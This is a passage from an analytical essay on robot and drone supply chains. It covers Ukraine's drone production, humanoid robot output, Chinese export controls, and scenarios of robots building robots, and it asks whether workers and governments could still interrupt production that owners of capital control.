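| Months of fighting | Starts with 100,000, gains 3,000 a month | Starts with none, gains 3,000 a month | Starts with none, gains 6,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
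| 6 | 37,300 | 11,100 | 22,100 |
| 12 | 20,800 | 14,000 | 27,900 |
| 24 | 15,400 | 14,900 | 29,900 |

Doubling output or halving the loss rate doubles the fleet. A side that starts with no robots but builds them twice as fast as its opponent pulls ahead in the tenth month. Under Lanchester's square law, a fleet twice as large has four times the fighting strength.

But that side first has to survive nine months with fewer machines than its enemy. After one month it has 6,000 against 83,000, and in a real war an enemy that large would probably destroy much more than 20 per cent of them. Replacement decides long wars between sides that can both hold out, but a ruler who could crush a revolt in three weeks would need only the machines he started with.

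### How many drones and robots factories make

Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a study of the country's drone industry. In July 2026 President Zelensky said it was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026)). Nearly all are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. A November estimate in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) put FPV output at 8 to 9 million for the year. Many explode on their first flight, so Ukraine's strength in FPV drones depends almost entirely on the roughly 25,000 its workshops finish each day. It makes far fewer long-range drones, about 300 a day, but plans to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range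 Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026)).

Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia is replacing its missiles as fast as it fires them and has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year to exhaust Ukraine's air defences (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). Leaked documents described in Vivdych's *Russia's secret drone math* (2026) suggest that a single new carbon-fibre plant could provide bodies for 28,000 more long-range drones a year, raising output of that type by 78 per cent by 2029.

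Humanoid robots are still rare by comparison. Companies shipped 13,000 to 16,000 worldwide in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Stanciuc's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (2026). Counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

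The lower figures are more believable because AgiBot and Unitree, which together have about three-quarters of the market, had only ever made roughly 38,000 humanoids by late summer. AgiBot reported 20,000 by September (Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) and Unitree 18,000 by August (Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026). The highest count may include wheeled robots, which Unitree's figure excludes.

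Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of 28,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). If each lasted three years and output stayed the same, the fleet would level off at 150,000, compared with more than three billion human workers worldwide. An owner could not yet replace an army or a workforce with humanoids, though output is growing very fast.

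### The links in the chain

A robotic supply chain consists of the mines, factories, chips, energy and transport that make, power and replace robots and drones. It starts with minerals such as neodymium, which factories combine with iron and boron to make strong magnets. The magnets go into motors, which batteries power. Chips run the software that controls the machine, and workers assemble the parts. Once the machine is in use, someone has to charge and repair it.

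China is strong in most of these links. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces materials in nearly every drone on both sides of the war in Ukraine to Chinese factories and refineries. One Chinese company, DJI, has 80 per cent of the world's consumer drone market, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*.

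| Link | Who dominates it | How many people it employs |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals and magnets | China makes about 90% of the main type of rare-earth magnet (CSIS) | MP Materials, the main US producer, had about 800 employees in 2024 |
| Motors, gears and sensors | More than half of the 100 key suppliers are Chinese (Stanciuc) | Nidec of Japan, a leading motor maker, has about 100,000 |
| Batteries | China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and over 70% of its graphite for batteries (CSIS) | CATL of China, the largest maker, has about 130,000 |
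| Chips | Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones; China, Europe and Japan make many simpler ones | TSMC has over 80,000 |
| Software | US and Chinese companies lead in AI; volunteers help to maintain free autopilots | Several thousand at each of the largest AI developers |
| Assembly | China makes about 75% of drones (Snake Island Institute) and 97% of humanoids (Stanciuc) | DJI has about 14,000 |
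| Energy | China generates about a third of the world's electricity and makes over 80% of its solar panels | About 76 million worldwide, including related industries |
| Repair | No one country or company | About 6 million repair and maintenance workers in the United States alone |

Most of these people make or repair things other than drones and robots, and nobody seems to have counted those who work only on robots. The totals are also a poor measure of workers' leverage. MP Materials has only 800 employees, but its mine produces more than a tenth of the world's rare earths. If those employees stopped work, manufacturers would notice much sooner than if 800 mechanics did.

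Drones need very little of the materials China controls. A small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnets, according to CSIS, so 10 million drones with four motors each would need 200 to 600 tonnes. The world makes roughly 300,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Drone makers depend on China because other countries let it take over a dirty and expensive industry, not because magnets are scarce. A fairly small plant outside China could supply all of Ukraine's drones, so the dependence on Chinese magnets may not last.

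### What Chinese export controls have done

China has restricted exports of drones and parts in several rounds since 2023. It began with large drones, then required licences for engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment. In September 2024 it added motors, flight controllers and frames. Some parts tripled in price. In a survey of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers by the Snake Island Institute and an industry council, 40 per cent reported delayed deliveries from China, and all but one still imported something from there. The British defence think tank RUSI (2025) found that China was also limiting or closely checking Ukraine's access to magnets.

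The controls have made Ukraine less dependent on China, but it still relies on Chinese parts. China supplied nearly 90 per cent of Ukraine's imported drone parts by value in early 2024 and about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025. Those figures probably exaggerate the change, since Ukrainian companies also buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in countries such as Poland. By June 2026, some manufacturers still got up to 40 per cent of their components from China, and they had more trouble securing a steady supply than finding parts (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage*, 2026).

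American companies have had similar problems. In 2024 China cut off battery supplies to the US drone maker Skydio, which then had to ration batteries, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. In April 2025 Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world, said that China's new export licences for magnets had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla owned the robot's design and the factory, but it needed China's approval to import the magnets, and Musk said China wanted assurances that they were not for military use.

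China tightened its rules twice more in 2026. Since 5 August, it has individually reviewed each export of controlled drones and parts to the United States (张, 2026, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US*). New rules for exports to all countries took effect on 18 November. They cover autopilots and certain engines (Xinhua, 2026, *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items*) but ease exports of some products now in wide civilian use (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*).

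The November rules also affect Russia, because some of the engines go into its long-range drones. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that China supplies Russia with nearly 90 per cent of the critical technology restricted by Western sanctions. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner thanked China for the rules but said they left out some critical parts. It is too early to tell how strictly China will enforce the rules.

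### Robots that build robots

All of these restrictions work because the chain crosses borders and passes through many hands. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar consider what would happen if robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations those robots need. They assume that AI can already do all the thinking involved, so that only physical work holds back growth. They expect three stages:

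| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People who follow instructions from AI | Output grows about tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots | Robots and factories double about once a year |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopic machines that can build almost any structure | The machines double in days or weeks |

The last stage is very speculative and is based partly on how fast living things reproduce. Davidson and MacAskill use the same three stages in a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, and discuss the case for doubling every week.

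The one-year estimate depends on how much robots and their equipment produce relative to what they cost. Suppose a robot and its share of factories, mines and power plants cost $60,000. If together they produce $60,000 worth of new robots and equipment in a year, after making up for wear, the fleet doubles annually. If they produce half as much, doubling takes nearly two years. A 1980 NASA study had already proposed a 100-ton factory on the Moon that would copy itself in a year, though it would still need some electronics from Earth.

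Starting from 50,000 robots, it would take 17 doublings to pass 5 billion, or 17 years at one doubling a year. But Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. If the first doubling took a year and each one after it took 10 per cent less time than the last, all 17 would take a little over eight years.

Energy could limit the size and growth of a robot workforce. Five billion robots using an average of 500 watts each would need about 70 per cent of the electricity the world now generates. Running them would require new power plants, which also take energy to build. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so if half its output went to other uses, it would take two years to supply the energy for another panel.

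Materials might also run short. If 5 billion robots each contained 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, they would need 15 million tonnes in total, or about 50 years of current production. Engineers could design motors that use less rare-earth material, or none, but such motors tend to be heavier or less efficient.

Critics also argue that mines and factories take too long to build. A new mine can take three years even without permit delays. This alone would not stop robots from doubling every year, because builders can work on many mines at once. They would have to open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before, and use more of the robots to do it. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply becomes less convincing as companies run out of good deposits and have to dig more rock for each tonne of metal. Chip factories pose a similar problem because they also take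 years to build and depend on machines from very few suppliers.

These objections make weekly doubling look doubtful for a long time, but they are weaker against doubling every year or two. By one estimate in ChinaTechNews, humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026, although the numbers were tiny and people still did much of the work. Even if robots doubled only every three years, they would pass 5 billion in about half a century. For people without capital, the speed matters less than whether the supply chain still needs anyone who could refuse to take part.

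### Who can interrupt the chain

Many people can currently obstruct the production of robots. Workers can strike, residents can oppose a mine at a planning hearing, courts can stop a factory from breaking the law, and governments can refuse export licences. No single owner controls the whole supply chain. Someone building a private army of robots would need magnets from one country and chips from another, and would have to keep buying both to replace losses for as long as the fighting lasted.

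An interruption in deliveries would do more harm the faster the robots wore out. If deliveries stopped, the fleet of 15,000 in the earlier example would shrink to about 3,900 within six months. But if the robots only patrolled quiet streets, 2 per cent might fail each month, and about 13,300 would still be working after six months. Outsiders would therefore have much more influence over a ruler during a war than after the ruler had won it.

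Stockpiles would weaken this influence further. CSIS recommends that the United States keep reserves of magnets, carbon fibre and battery materials. These reserves would not have to be large. The magnets for a million small drones weigh 20 to 60 tonnes, which two or three lorries could carry. Batteries are harder to store because they lose capacity with age.

Governments also hold most of the power to interrupt the chain, and they use it for their own purposes. China's limits on drone sales to Myanmar, for example, helped the army against the rebels. The Snake Island Institute argues that China's 2024 restrictions hurt Ukraine more than Russia, because Chinese companies kept supplying Russia indirectly. People without capital would benefit from such controls only if a foreign government happened to oppose their rulers, or if they could influence their own government.

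Governments are also trying to bring the supply chain home. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials and to guarantee it a minimum price. This makes sense for a country that fears being cut off by a rival, and it creates jobs in the short run. But each link a country brings home leaves one fewer foreign government able to restrain its rulers. If machines later took over those jobs, the country's own workers could not restrain its rulers either.

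Workers would be in a good position to bargain during Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, because AI would still need millions of people to carry, weld and wire things. Even later, an owner who could make 99 per cent of a robot would depend on whoever made the last 1 per cent, unless the owner had stockpiled enough of that part to last until they learned to make it.

Once a robotic supply chain could mine, build, power and repair everything in it without outside help, no strike or export ban could stop it. Its owner might then face opposition only from rivals with chains of their own. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether one leading country could outgrow all the others combined, and whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building industry this way. Any such advantage could come from being able to override objections to a mine or a power plant more easily. Democracies would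 then be under pressure to take away their citizens' remaining ways to interrupt production.

### Whether a population could keep its own chain

Ukraine shows how much small workshops can do. It had 7 drone manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 two years later, according to the Snake Island Institute. In a later study, the institute put the number of companies making uncrewed systems at over 900. Many started with volunteers and parts from ordinary shops. Russian strikes on factories have kept much of the work in small, scattered workshops, the Kyiv Independent reports. One company, F-Drones, began in 2023 with only Chinese parts and was making almost everything in Ukraine by 2025, according to DroneXL (2026).

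But parts made in Ukraine are often assembled from imported pieces. Militarnyi reports that Ukrainian companies make 85 per cent of frames, 50 to 70 per cent of communication and control equipment, and no more than 25 per cent of motors and thermal cameras. Ukraine makes none of the tiny electronic components that go on circuit boards. A workshop that can cut frames and wind motors still cannot refine neodymium or make chips.

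Parts from friendlier countries cost more. A simple switching chip costs 20 to 30 cents from a Chinese supplier and $1 to $1.50 from an American or German one. A government at war can pay the difference, but a town whose residents had lost their wages might not be able to. Even buying 3,000 drones a month at $500 each would cost $18 million a year and sustain a fleet of only 15,000 at the earlier loss rate.

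Richer buyers can also purchase the suppliers themselves. The founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones was negotiating to buy the entire output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month. Before he could close the deal, Russian buyers bought the factory. People without capital would face the same problem, because capital owners could buy a supplier for less than they might lose in a long conflict.

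The workshops also had government support. Ukraine's parliament removed taxes on imported drones and parts, a government programme gave start-ups grants, and cities passed income tax to local brigades, which spent it on drones. Foreign allies paid for much else. A population in conflict with its own government would have none of this support, and the government could ban private drone production or require a licence for every motor. The nearest lawful equivalent would be for towns and cooperatives to openly own workshops that make useful goods, such as farm robots and pumps, while they still had political support.

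Repair might be the easiest part of the supply chain to keep, because it depends more on skill and spare parts than on large factories. But manufacturers can prevent it by locking the software. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere, accusing it of forcing farmers to take many repairs to its own dealers. A law giving owners the right to repair their machines would do little for people who own none, but it would stop a supplier from shutting down a community's robots by refusing to service them.

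Ukraine's workshops can buy cheap motors and cameras largely because millions of people around the world buy toys, phones and camera drones. Civilians and soldiers use the same parts, so a government that wants to sell to civilians finds it hard to cut off soldiers. If most people lost their incomes, that consumer market could shrink or disappear, leaving the workshops with no ordinary shops to buy from.
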